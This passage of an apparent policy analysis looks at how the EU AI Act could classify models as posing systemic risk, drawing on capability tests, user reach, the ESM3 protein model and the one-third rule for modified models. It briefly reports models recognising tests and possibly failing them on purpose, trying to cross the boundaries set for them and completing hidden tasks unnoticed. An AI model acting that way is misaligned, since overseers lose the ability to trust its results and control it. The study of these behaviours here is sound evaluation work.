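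Evaluators who want to measure what a model can do have to keep it from refusing. Anthropic, for example, tested Claude Opus 5.5, its leading general-release model in September 2026, without the extra safeguards it applies in its products.

Vanschoren found plenty of safety benchmarks, including 144 in a single survey, but many are narrow, and some use AI-written questions, which can be unreliable. In 2025, benchmarks covered the Code's four risks unevenly.

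| Risk | State of the tests in 2025 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Quite mature | Meta's CyberSecEval, which covers offensive skills, targeted phishing and whether attackers can hijack a model with planted instructions |
| CBRN | Several efforts under way | Tests of whether a model, including one stripped of its safeguards, could help someone develop biological or chemical weapons |
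| Harmful manipulation | Early | MakeMePay, in which one AI model tries to persuade another to hand over money |
| Loss of control | Early | METR's time horizon |

### Questions and answers

The cheapest tests are sets of questions with known answers. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, asks about practical problems in virology laboratories. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading model did better on this test than 94% of expert virologists.

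This is good evidence that the model has specialist knowledge, and evaluators can put the same questions to several models and compare them. It doesn't show whether a malicious amateur could use that knowledge. Zhang and colleagues studied this by giving biology novices questions and computer-based tasks from eight benchmarks. Some novices could use language models, and others had only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the benchmarks had results from experts who used the internet but no AI, and the novices with models beat the experts on three of them.

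The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which weakens the comparison with them. The study was also small. Ten people did all the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between the two conditions, and 47 others did the programming tasks. Still, the gain from using a model was large, and it could probably have been larger, because the models alone often did better than the novices using them.

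### A simulated network attack

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that people or models can attack safely. The UK government's AI Security Institute built one called "The Last Ones", modeled on a company's network. A full attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete the whole attack. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

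This test resembles a real attack more closely than any set of questions does, because the model had to carry out a long chain of actions itself. A complete attack also proves that the model can carry one out under those conditions, however often it fails. An attacker can try again after a failure, and if each independent attempt has a 30% chance of success, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success.

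But the conditions were easy. The model started with access to the network, no defenders were watching, and it faced no penalty for setting off alerts. The institute concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that it already has access to, but can't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence intervals for the success rate are wide, running from about 7% to 65% for the April result and from about 26% to 88% for the May result. If the two versions were equally good, a difference this large would occur by chance more than a third of the time.

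A second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, provides better evidence of improvement. The April version never completed it, but the May version did in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute had warned in April that the failure didn't necessarily show that the model was weak at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck on ordinary office computers earlier in the simulation. An official who relied on the April result would have been wrong within weeks, even though no new model had been released.

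### A trial with 153 novices

Unlike the other designs, a randomised trial can show whether access to a model makes people more likely to succeed at a dangerous task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind conducted in a physical laboratory.

In a randomized trial in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone over eight weeks on five tasks that model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned to use either only the internet or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. Participants worked with harmless stand-ins, and assessors judged the samples without knowing which group they came from.

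The main measure, which the researchers had fixed in advance, was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

Too few people in either group succeeded for the trial to show that the models were useless. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, it would have needed more than 300 people in each group for an 80% chance.

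Other results suggest that the models gave some help. In the cell task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was larger and statistically significant. The group with models also got further on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Using a statistical model that combined all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

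Zhang and colleagues found a far larger effect with many of the same models, probably because the tasks differed. A model can answer a written question, but it can't handle a pipette or keep a cell culture free of contamination. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Participants had four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. The models were also out of date by the time the study appeared in February 2026, as Anthropic had moved from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6.

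### Ratings by the developers

Developers define their own danger levels and combine several kinds of tests with expert opinion to decide whether a model has reached one. They publish the outcome in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

In September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. A month earlier, the company had said only that it could not rule out this level.

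Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make known weapons. CB-2 concerns new kinds of weapons, which normally require rare expertise. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

The CB-1 rating is a precaution. When Anthropic rated Claude Mythos 5.1 earlier that month, it said it was hard to be fully confident that any model had passed this level. It gave Opus 5.5 the same rating because the model was broadly as capable as earlier ones that the company had "conservatively treated" this way. Anthropic applies the safeguards because it can't rule out the danger, so the rating is compatible with the inconclusive laboratory trial.

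For CB-2, Anthropic relied heavily on experts who worked with Opus 5.5 and looked for its weaknesses. They found that the model struggled to come up with new ideas and sometimes misrepresented research because it relied on papers' abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users outside the relevant field did not notice. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace scarce human experts.

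Experts can notice poor judgement that an automated test would miss, but their verdict is hard for others to check. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the same finding for Mythos 5.1, agrees with Anthropic on the public evidence. But the reviewers note that fewer than ten experts may have taken part, with only three assessing chemical weapons. Anthropic had also not disclosed any independent check of this finding, although it had given outside evaluators a near-final version of the model to test for other risks. In *Claude Fable 5*, its system card from June 2026, Anthropic itself called its CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

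| Type of test | What a positive result supports | What a negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | The model has dangerous knowledge | Whether better prompts or tools would have drawn it out |
| Simulated environment | The model can carry out the task under the test conditions | Whether it could do so with more attempts or a larger budget |
| Randomised human trial | Access to the model makes people of this kind more likely to succeed | Whether the trial was too small, or other users would do better |
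| Expert judgement | Specialists regard the model as dangerous | Whether other specialists would agree |

### Tests that find too little

Most of these problems make a model look less dangerous than it is. The most common is weak elicitation, which means that testers didn't do enough to bring out a model's full ability. The AI Security Institute sometimes limits models deliberately. In a set of shorter cyber tasks, it allows only 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate how long a task would have to be for them to fail. In the cyber ranges, it allowed 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving when it reached that limit.

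The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 raised a similar concern about an RNA design test. Human participants could spend up to three hours on it, while the model had one million tokens, which would cost about $50, and two hours of tool use. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on another system card, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to counting failures that a competent user would have prevented, such as the model sitting idle for eight hours of a 24-hour experiment.

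How much help a model should get in a test depends on what the test is for. To find out what untrained people could do with a model, an evaluator should let them use it and count their mistakes as part of the result. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities concerns the model, so tests for classification should come closer to measuring what a skilled user could achieve. Both biology studies used novices, so their results are low estimates by that standard.

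A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the rate at which a model recognised tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during a single experimental OpenAI training run. A model that recognises a test does not necessarily change its behaviour. But evaluators can usually detect recognition only if the model mentions it in its reasoning, so the true rate could be higher.

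Test awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested, matters most when the result is reassuring, because the model could have failed on purpose or behaved unusually well. A model can't fake success at a difficult task such as taking over a simulated network, so test awareness is a bigger problem for tests of willingness than for tests that require such success.

### Manipulation and loss of control

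Success is harder to define for manipulation on the scale that the Code covers than for weapons or cyberattacks. Several of the benchmarks that Vanschoren lists measure other things. ToxiGen concerns hate speech, and TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. MakeMePay comes closer to testing manipulation, but its target is another AI model, which may be easier or harder to persuade than a person.

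Researchers can test a model's persuasiveness on people, and Hong and colleagues cite randomised trials on political persuasion as an example of how informative such experiments can be. These trials can show that a conversation with a model changes someone's mind, but the effect on a whole society is harder to estimate because people also hear from friends, opponents and the news, and a change of opinion may fade. Evaluators also can't ethically defraud people or try to distort a real election to test a model's abilities.

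The main loss-of-control measure in Vanschoren's review is METR's time horizon, which shows how long a model can work without help. A model that can't work alone for long is unlikely to escape human control, so a low score is somewhat reassuring. A high score shows that the model can work alone, which is also what customers pay for, but it gives little evidence about whether the model would resist being corrected or shut down.

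Developers now test for such behaviour more directly. Anthropic found that its recent models occasionally try to cross the boundaries set for them and can sometimes complete a hidden task unnoticed when nobody can read their reasoning. It is unclear how much of this should count as systemic risk. In a weapons trial, evaluators can compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet, but they have no similar comparison for a model that acts on its own.

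Anthropic has also considered events outside these tests when estimating the overall risk that its models will act in harmful ways it did not intend. In August 2026, it raised the estimate from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity testing had made the company less certain.

### Using the results in a classification

A positive result can be strong evidence for designating a model. Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the Act's threshold, and the model takes over the institute's simulated network in 4 of 10 attempts, compared with 5 for the best model on the market. The Commission could cite this result under Annex XIII, which mentions autonomy and the use of tools. Because other models have taken the same test, the result would also help show whether the danger is greater at the frontier, as the best reading of "specific to high-impact capabilities"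 requires. It would not settle the case, because the Act doesn't say whether matching the best models in one field is enough.

Negative results are much weaker evidence for a rebuttal. A provider must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, and finding no dangerous capability in biology leaves the other three risks open. Negative results could also be misleading. The trial by Hong and colleagues found no statistically significant help for novices, even though it included o3 and Claude Opus 4, which the Code's drafters counted among the most advanced models of the time. If that result had been enough for a rebuttal, OpenAI and Anthropic could have used it to argue that their models posed no systemic biological risk.

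Trials are also too slow for the procedure. A provider must submit any rebuttal with its notification, often before the model exists. Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks for the laboratory work alone and published their results six months later. Cyber ranges and automated tests are quicker, but they still require a trained model.

Dangerous-capability tests are better suited to guiding the duties that follow classification than to classifying models. An uncertain result is still useful for those duties because a provider can adjust its safeguards by degrees. For example, Anthropic concluded that neither Opus 5.5 nor the smaller Sonnet 5.5 had reached CB-2, but it restricted access to sensitive biology more tightly in Opus 5.5, which is much better at the relevant research.

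The Commission could also use developers' own ratings as evidence. A company that has publicly rated its model "Critical" for cyberattacks would struggle to argue that the model poses no systemic risk. This would rarely matter for flagship models, since their training compute would normally put them in the systemic-risk category. It could matter for smaller models such as Haiku 5.5, whose training compute Anthropic does not give in its summary. But CB-1 is a precautionary rating, and if the Commission treated it as an admission, companies would have a reason to stop assigning such ratings. The Commission would do better to ask for the test results behind the rating and judge them itself.

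## Measures of a model's reach in the EU market

Training compute, benchmarks and dangerous-capability tests help indicate what a model can do. Annex XIII also requires the Commission to consider reach, meaning how widely people and businesses in the EU use the model. Recital 110 of the Act states that systemic risks increase with both capabilities and reach.

Reach matters partly because many products can depend on the same model. If a model tends to overlook a certain kind of contract clause, every legal product built on it may do the same. A law firm that checks one product's answer against another's could get the same mistake twice without knowing that both products run on one model.

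Small effects can also add up across many users. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), another external study for the JRC, focuses on bias. A chatbot that gives slanted answers about politics may barely affect any one user, but it could shift public debate if millions of people use it. The study's other examples include gender stereotypes in creative writing and misleading answers about climate change.

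The researchers expect these harms to be less severe than those from frontier capabilities, because they don't think reach alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe. But the harms arise from ordinary use, and the researchers say such harms are "almost certainly" happening already. They infer this from the models' number of users and do not measure any effect on opinion.

### Ten thousand business users

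Under criterion (f) of Annex XIII, the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the internal market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. Criterion (g), the number of registered end users, has no threshold. The presumption covers only market impact, so the Commission must still decide whether to classify the model as posing systemic risk.

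"Made available" seems to include businesses that could use a model but never have. On that reading, a cloud company with 50,000 business customers in the EU could take a model past the threshold just by adding it to its catalogue. The annex also doesn't specify who a business must be registered with, or whether a firm with 500 staff accounts counts as one user or 500. "Established in the Union" fits a firm better than it fits an employee, so the firm probably counts as one user.

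The Digital Markets Act also has a threshold of 10,000 business users, but it counts only those active during the year and requires 45 million monthly end users as well. Unlike the AI Act, it has an annex on how to count users, which requires companies to come to "the best approximation possible", according to the copy published by Prighter, a compliance company.

A popular developer could easily have more than 10,000 EU business customers. OpenAI had more than 9 million paid business accounts worldwide in February 2026, according to Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн*, a Russian trade article relaying a Bloomberg report. If one in 900 of those accounts belonged to a separate EU business, OpenAI would reach 10,000. But these customers may use different models, and Röttger and colleagues found very little public information on how many people use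 any particular model, especially in the EU.

### The JRC study's proposal

Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model by giving it an input and receiving a response. This includes people who type a question into a chatbot, but not those who read an AI-written article or receive an automated decision. The researchers exclude indirect exposure because otherwise nearly every internet user would count as reached by the major models.

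Counting only direct users makes reach easier to measure but omits some of the people a flaw could harm. If three bank employees use a model to assess 200,000 loan applications, the model's reach is three. The measure also leaves out the importance of the setting, although a fault in a model with few users could do the most damage in places such as a hospital or a power grid.

They propose three monthly counts for each model:

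- registered users who send it more than a set number of requests through an app or website
- internet (IP) addresses that do the same without an account
- users who send it more than a set number of requests through an application programming interface (API), which connects other companies' software to the model

The minimum for counting someone as a user should be more than one request, to exclude people who try a model once, but low enough to include casual users. Counting API users is better than counting API keys (the codes that identify a customer's software), because one customer can have many keys and a key isn't tied to one model. The number of requests is a poor measure of reach, since one customer can send millions.

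Organisations that offer access to the model, including cloud companies that resell it and businesses that run it for their own staff, would report these figures. The AI Office would then add up the reports for each model. Röttger and colleagues call all these organisations "providers", using the term more broadly than the Act does, and they leave open whether the Act allows the AI Office to demand such reports.

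One proposal would require a company to report once it has thousands of users, a rule expected to cover hundreds of companies. Reach would count towards systemic risk only when a model had millions of users. The proposal leaves the exact thresholds open and recommends collecting reports for several months before setting them, because nobody yet knows how users are spread across models.

The researchers reject two approaches that don't rely on providers' reports. Downloads, online mentions and search trends indicate popularity, but not how many people in the EU use a model in a given month. Surveys could measure the use of ChatGPT, but people often don't know which version of which model they are using, and regular surveys of a large sample would be expensive.

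If each version is counted separately and a company replaces its model every two months, the old version's user count falls to almost zero and the new version's count starts from scratch, even though the same people keep using the same app. The AI Office would need a rule for combining user counts across versions.

### What 45 million users means under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act already imposes heavier duties on online platforms and search engines that average at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU, about 10% of the population. Companies calculate the average over six months and must publish a new figure at least twice a year.

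The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023) counts people without an account and anyone who merely views content on a platform. To be counted for a search engine, a person must submit a query and see the results, which is close to the JRC study's idea of direct interaction. Companies should avoid counting someone with two devices as two people, but the duty to count does not permit them to track people to do so. They may leave out bots if they can identify them.

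The companies supply the figures, but the Commission can request more information and use other data if it gives the company a chance to respond. When the first figures were due in February 2023, a Commission spokesperson complained that some platforms had published only estimates, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission reminds online platforms and search engines of obligation*.

The fashion retailer Zalando said that only about 30 million people a month saw products from outside sellers, the part of its shop that counts as a platform. The General Court (2025) allowed the Commission to count all 83 million people who used the site, because Zalando could not tell which of them had seen those products. The AI Act has no equivalent rule, but the AI Office could make a similar argument against a company that doesn't record which model serves which user.

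The Commission also used data from two market research companies, SensorTower and Similarweb, to calculate user numbers for the 2023 supervision fee (*TikTok Technology v Commission*, General Court, 2025). The General Court annulled the fee decision because the Commission should have set out its method in a delegated act. Garot's commentary on the Zalando and fee cases, *On the importance of "average monthly active recipients" (AMAR)*, argues that the Commission should now adopt one method for all purposes. Traffic data would help less under the AI Act, since visits to an app don't reveal which model answered.

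On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* states that the companies themselves had declared at least 45 million users. OpenAI's published figures cover only ChatGPT's search features:

| Six months to the end of | Average monthly users in the EU |
|---|---|
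| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* gives the first figure, and Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* gives the third. The latest figure, from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, is more than four times the threshold.

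*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that search users are "only a slice" of ChatGPT's EU users, since people can use ChatGPT without searching the web. The search-user figures also omit everyone who uses OpenAI's models through other companies' products, and they don't distinguish between the models that run ChatGPT. OpenAI warns against relying on its latest figure for any other purpose. The figure is still good evidence that these models together reach far more than the "millions" in the JRC study, but it can't show how many people any one of them reaches.

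### One model, four ways to use it

Suppose that Rowan, a fictional company, trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the compute threshold. The model is about as capable as the best models of two years earlier. Rowan offers it in its own app and through an API, lets a cloud company resell access, and publishes the weights. In one month, the model has these users in the EU:

| Route | Users | Who can count them |
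|---|---|---|
| Rowan's app | 3 million people with accounts; 1 million IP addresses without | Rowan |
| Rowan's API | 8,000 businesses, whose products have 5 million users | Rowan sees the businesses, and each business sees its own users |
| Cloud reseller | 4,000 businesses, whose products have 2 million users | The reseller sees the businesses, and each business sees its own users |
| Downloaded copies | Unknown | Nobody |

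**Double counting.** Rowan and the reseller have 12,000 business customers between them, enough for the presumption. But if 2,500 businesses buy from both, the total is only 9,500 different businesses, which is too few. Neither company can detect the overlap from its own records. If the AI Office could obtain both customer lists, it could match them by VAT or company registration number.

People are harder to match across products, so some may be counted more than once. The JRC study's method adds the people and IP addresses in the table to the 12,000 API customers, for a total of about 11 million users. If 2 million people use two of these products, the true number is about 9 million. Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to have a negligible effect. That seems right for the API customers, who add only about 0.1% to the total, but nobody knows how many people use several products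 built on one model.

**Indirect users.** Rowan sees its 8,000 API customers but not those customers' 5 million users. The JRC study proposes that these businesses report how many users they have, but only above a certain threshold. If the threshold were 5,000 and 300 of the businesses had 2,000 users each, the AI Office would miss 600,000 people.

Criterion (g) refers to registered end users, so the million IP addresses from unregistered users would not count. Rowan could lower its official figure by letting more people use the app without an account. IP addresses are also a rough measure of how many people use the app, because an office can share one and a phone can use several in a day.

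**Open weights.** Rowan can see how often people download the model from its website, but one download could serve 30,000 employees or nobody, and people can pass copies on. The JRC study leaves out individuals who run a model only for themselves, on the expectation that they won't number in the millions. Companies with many users would have to report, but the AI Office may not know which companies to ask. Its count for an open model would therefore probably be too low, and a closed model with the same number of users could appear to have greater reach.

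The Commission could settle some of these questions by using its power to update Annex XIII. It could define "business user", specify whether resellers' customers count, and require that users be active, but these changes would not make it possible to count downloaded copies.

### Is reach enough without high capabilities?

If the AI Office establishes that more than 10,000 EU businesses use Rowan's model, the European Commission could support designating it by citing the words "capabilities or an impact" in Article 51 and the recital that treats reach as an alternative to capability. The Commission's examples of systemic risk also include harmful discrimination and disinformation at scale, which are similar to the harms that concern Röttger and colleagues.

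However, the Act defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of models, and Hacker and colleagues consider those capabilities "essential" to proving systemic risk. The recital on reach gives their view some support, because its sentence about reach begins with the statement that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities".

The JRC study strengthens this objection. Röttger and colleagues argue that any reasonably capable language model can be biased, so the risks from reach are largely independent of frontier capabilities. This is a good reason to worry about a popular but mediocre model, but a risk that almost any language model can create is hard to describe as specific to the most capable models.

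A provider could reasonably expect to win on this point, because a recital can help interpret an article but can't override it. The Commission's best reply is that the words "or an impact" must add something to "capabilities", but they can do so without making reach sufficient. If Rowan's model were only slightly behind the best models, its use by thousands of businesses could tip the decision towards designation. For a model two years behind, the Commission would be relying on user numbers to make up for a large gap in capability.

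Designation might not help much with bias either. Bias is not among the four risks that the Code requires every signatory to examine, and protecting the weights from theft would achieve little because Rowan has published them. Röttger and colleagues reply that most of the duties, such as reporting on a model's risks, are general enough to cover bias.

For the largest services, the Digital Services Act already covers many of the same harms. ChatGPT must comply by January 2027 with duties to assess and reduce risks to elections, fundamental rights and users' well-being. But that law's threshold of 45 million users applies to each service separately. Rowan's app has about 4 million users, and its customers' products have 7 million between them, so none of these services would come close. The AI Act could cover the model behind them all, but the Commission would need evidence of the model's capabilities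 as well as a count of its users.

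## Specialised and modified models as test cases

The criteria of compute, benchmarks, tests for dangerous capabilities and reach are easiest to apply to a large language model that one company trains from scratch, and harder to apply to a model that handles only scientific data or one that a second company has modified or distilled from another model.

### ESM3, a model for proteins

The company EvolutionaryScale developed ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins. ESM3 works with a protein's chain of amino acids, its three-dimensional shape and its biological function. A user supplies part of this information, such as a fragment of the chain or some keywords for the function, and ESM3 predicts the rest. Researchers can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, for free. The versions with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters are available only through the company's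 API, which has safety filters.

In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) conclude that the Act does not appear to regulate ESM3 in any meaningful way. They argue that its provider should have the duties that come with systemic risk, without claiming that it already has them, and propose designation as one remedy.

Their argument starts from the biorisk chain, a model of the seven steps between deciding to carry out a biological attack and releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of these steps easier: designing the agent, building it, learning from tests and turning it into a weapon. An attacker has to complete every step, so small gains can multiply. With a 50% chance at each of the seven steps, an attack would succeed about 0.8% of the time. Raising four of those chances to 60% would double the figure to 1.6%.

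But nobody has measured how much ESM3 raises any of these chances. Qureshi and colleagues rated each step from the model's documentation and describe their ratings as subjective. They also cite researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. The ratings are much weaker evidence than a laboratory trial, though they may be enough to justify running one.

### Is a model limited to proteins general-purpose?

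Article 51 classifies only general-purpose models as posing systemic risk, so ESM3's dangers matter under it only if ESM3 is a general-purpose model. The Act requires such a model to show "significant generality" and to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, but it does not define either requirement.

Under the indicative criterion in the European Commission's guidelines, a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or audio), or images or video from text. Developers use roughly this much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The Commission's eight examples range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission raised the threshold from 10^22 FLOP in an earlier draft after deciding that some of its original examples, which universities and non-profits had trained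 purely for research, were unrepresentative. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, when the guidelines came out Epoch AI knew of at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be.

Qureshi and colleagues state that even the smallest ESM3 took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times the indicator. This does not fit their other figures. With 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion training tokens, the usual formula gives:

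6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

The developer would have had to run through the data about 165 times to reach the higher number with the downloadable version. That number probably belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version, for which one pass would take about 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If so, the downloadable version, which worries the researchers most, falls well short of the indicator's compute threshold.

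All versions of ESM3 may fail to meet the language criterion. The Commission chose language because models can use it "to communicate, store knowledge, and reason", which points to human language. ESM3 produces strings of letters that stand for amino acids, which could be called a language only in a broader sense. It also accepts keywords for a protein's function, but this is much more limited than conversation. The Commission's examples of models outside the scope include one trained specifically to model weather patterns or physical systems.

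Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the guidelines provide no clear way to classify biological models as general-purpose. They do not discuss paragraph 20, which allows exceptions in both directions. A model that does not meet the indicator is still general-purpose if, "exceptionally", it displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP meets the indicator but is not general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also describes the indicator as "not an absolute rule". The Commission could therefore classify ESM3 as general-purpose without changing its guidelines if it found the model general enough.

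The protein model ESM3 arguably qualifies as a general-purpose AI model under the text of the Act. Under Recital 98, models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale, should be considered general. In self-supervision, a model learns by predicting hidden parts of its data, which is how ESM3 learned about proteins. The recital doesn't mention language. In its questions and answers, the European Commission accepts that a model can be general within a single modality if that modality is flexible enough, although its examples are text, audio, images and video. ESM3 can also perform several tasks, including generating new proteins, predicting protein shapes and labelling protein functions.

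The case against classifying the model as general-purpose seems stronger. These tasks all concern one kind of object, and most involve filling in missing information about a protein. If that made a model general, a weather model that predicted rain, wind and temperature might qualify too. Read literally, Recital 98 would cover almost any large self-supervised model in science, so the words "wide range of distinct tasks" in the Act's definition would add little. A court could still disagree, since none has interpreted the definition.

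### Could the Commission designate ESM3?

If the Commission did find ESM3 to be general-purpose, it would have to rely on Annex XIII to classify the model as posing systemic risk, because even the largest version used only about a tenth of the 10^25 FLOP training compute threshold. Qureshi and colleagues point out that the annex names biological sequences as a type of input and output to consider, and they cite the 2024 paper on ESM3 as evidence that the model is at the frontier of protein design.

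The legislators had biological sequences in mind, since the annex mentions them. But the annex applies only to models that are already general-purpose, so the mention doesn't show that they meant to include models that handle only biological data. A language model that can also read DNA would fit the wording just as well. The Commission would also need newer evidence of ESM3's standing, and would have to argue that leading in one field makes a model equivalent to the most advanced general-purpose models.

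A designation could do little about the downloadable version, because EvolutionaryScale can't take back copies that people already have. But it could require EvolutionaryScale to assess and limit the risks of the larger versions, which the company still controls.

Qureshi and colleagues consider designation the easiest short-term remedy, preferably combined with new guidelines that drop the language requirement or recognise generality within one field. The Commission can revise its guidelines on its own, but they can't broaden the Act's definition. Amending Article 51 to cover dangerous models that aren't general-purpose would solve the problem directly, though it would take years. Another option is the EU's export controls on dual-use goods, but these cover only some biotechnology, not the weights of biological models, and would not stop misuse inside the EU. An amendment seems the soundest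 remedy, because the concern is what ESM3 could help people do with proteins, which doesn't depend on how general it is.

### The one-third rule

Suppose that Hazel, a fictional company, downloads a model that another company trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Hazel uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to fine-tune it so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. The original provider had the duties of a systemic-risk provider, but it isn't obvious that Hazel has any of them.

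The European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Hazel, that threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Its fine-tuning was far below this, at one-fifteenth of the original compute.

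If Hazel can't find out or estimate the original figure, a substitute applies.

| What Hazel knows about the original model | Hazel's threshold |
|---|---|
| It took 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| It poses systemic risk, but its compute is unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| It is an ordinary general-purpose model, and its compute is unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

A modification of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore make Hazel a provider only if it didn't know the original model's compute. The original developer can change Hazel's legal position by publishing that figure.

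The April 2025 draft was much stricter, setting the threshold for modifiers at about 3 × 10^21 FLOP regardless of the original model's size, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. Hazel would have exceeded it by a factor of more than 600. The Commission moved to a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. It acknowledges that few current modifications will reach the one-third threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

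The one-third rule is only an indicator, however. The underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk, and removing the safeguards from a frontier model could well be one. Hazel could reply that the risk existed before the fine-tuning, since the Commission ignores safeguards when it classifies models, but a risk already present in a model can still grow when someone removes the protection against it. The text can be read as making Hazel a provider, but the Commission's *General FAQ* describes the one-third rule as though it were the whole test, and a company that relied on the FAQ would have reason to complain.

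If Hazel became a provider, the modified model would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities because the original was a systemic-risk model. Hazel would have to notify the Commission and take on the safety duties. Its documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data would need to cover only the modification.

The Commission expects a modification using more than a third of the original compute to change a model so much that the original provider couldn't reasonably have foreseen the new risks. That supports the rule for large modifications, but the Commission offers no evidence that smaller ones leave the risks unchanged. The law firm DLA Piper reports having seen fine-tuning quickly alter a model's capabilities with modest data and far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission's reasoning suggests that the original provider should foresee smaller changes.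 A provider that publishes the weights of a frontier model should therefore assume in its risk assessment that someone like Hazel will remove the safeguards.

If the original developer had done the same fine-tuning itself, the altered model would have counted as the same model and stayed in the systemic-risk category, and the developer would have been responsible for assessing it. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, explains that the one-third rule applies only to other companies. The guidelines do not explain how to treat a series of modifications. Five companies could each add 2 × 10^24 FLOP, one after another, and together match the 10^25 threshold, though no single company would come near it.

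### Measuring the change in behaviour

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the JRC, proposes two ways to measure how a modification changes a model's behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues set no thresholds, which they regard as a matter for policy and law, and report no tests of their own.

The researchers prefer to compare capability profiles. The evaluator uses the same ADeLe method as the JRC study on generality to give each model a level in each of four broad cognitive domains, then adds up the differences between the two models. If the original is at level 4 in every domain and the modified version reaches 4, 4, 5 and 4.5, the distance is 0 + 0 + 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. They chose this measure partly because successive changes in the same direction add up, which would help with a chain of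 modifications like the one above.

The other approach compares the models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions. Two good models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure, called CAPA, corrects for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

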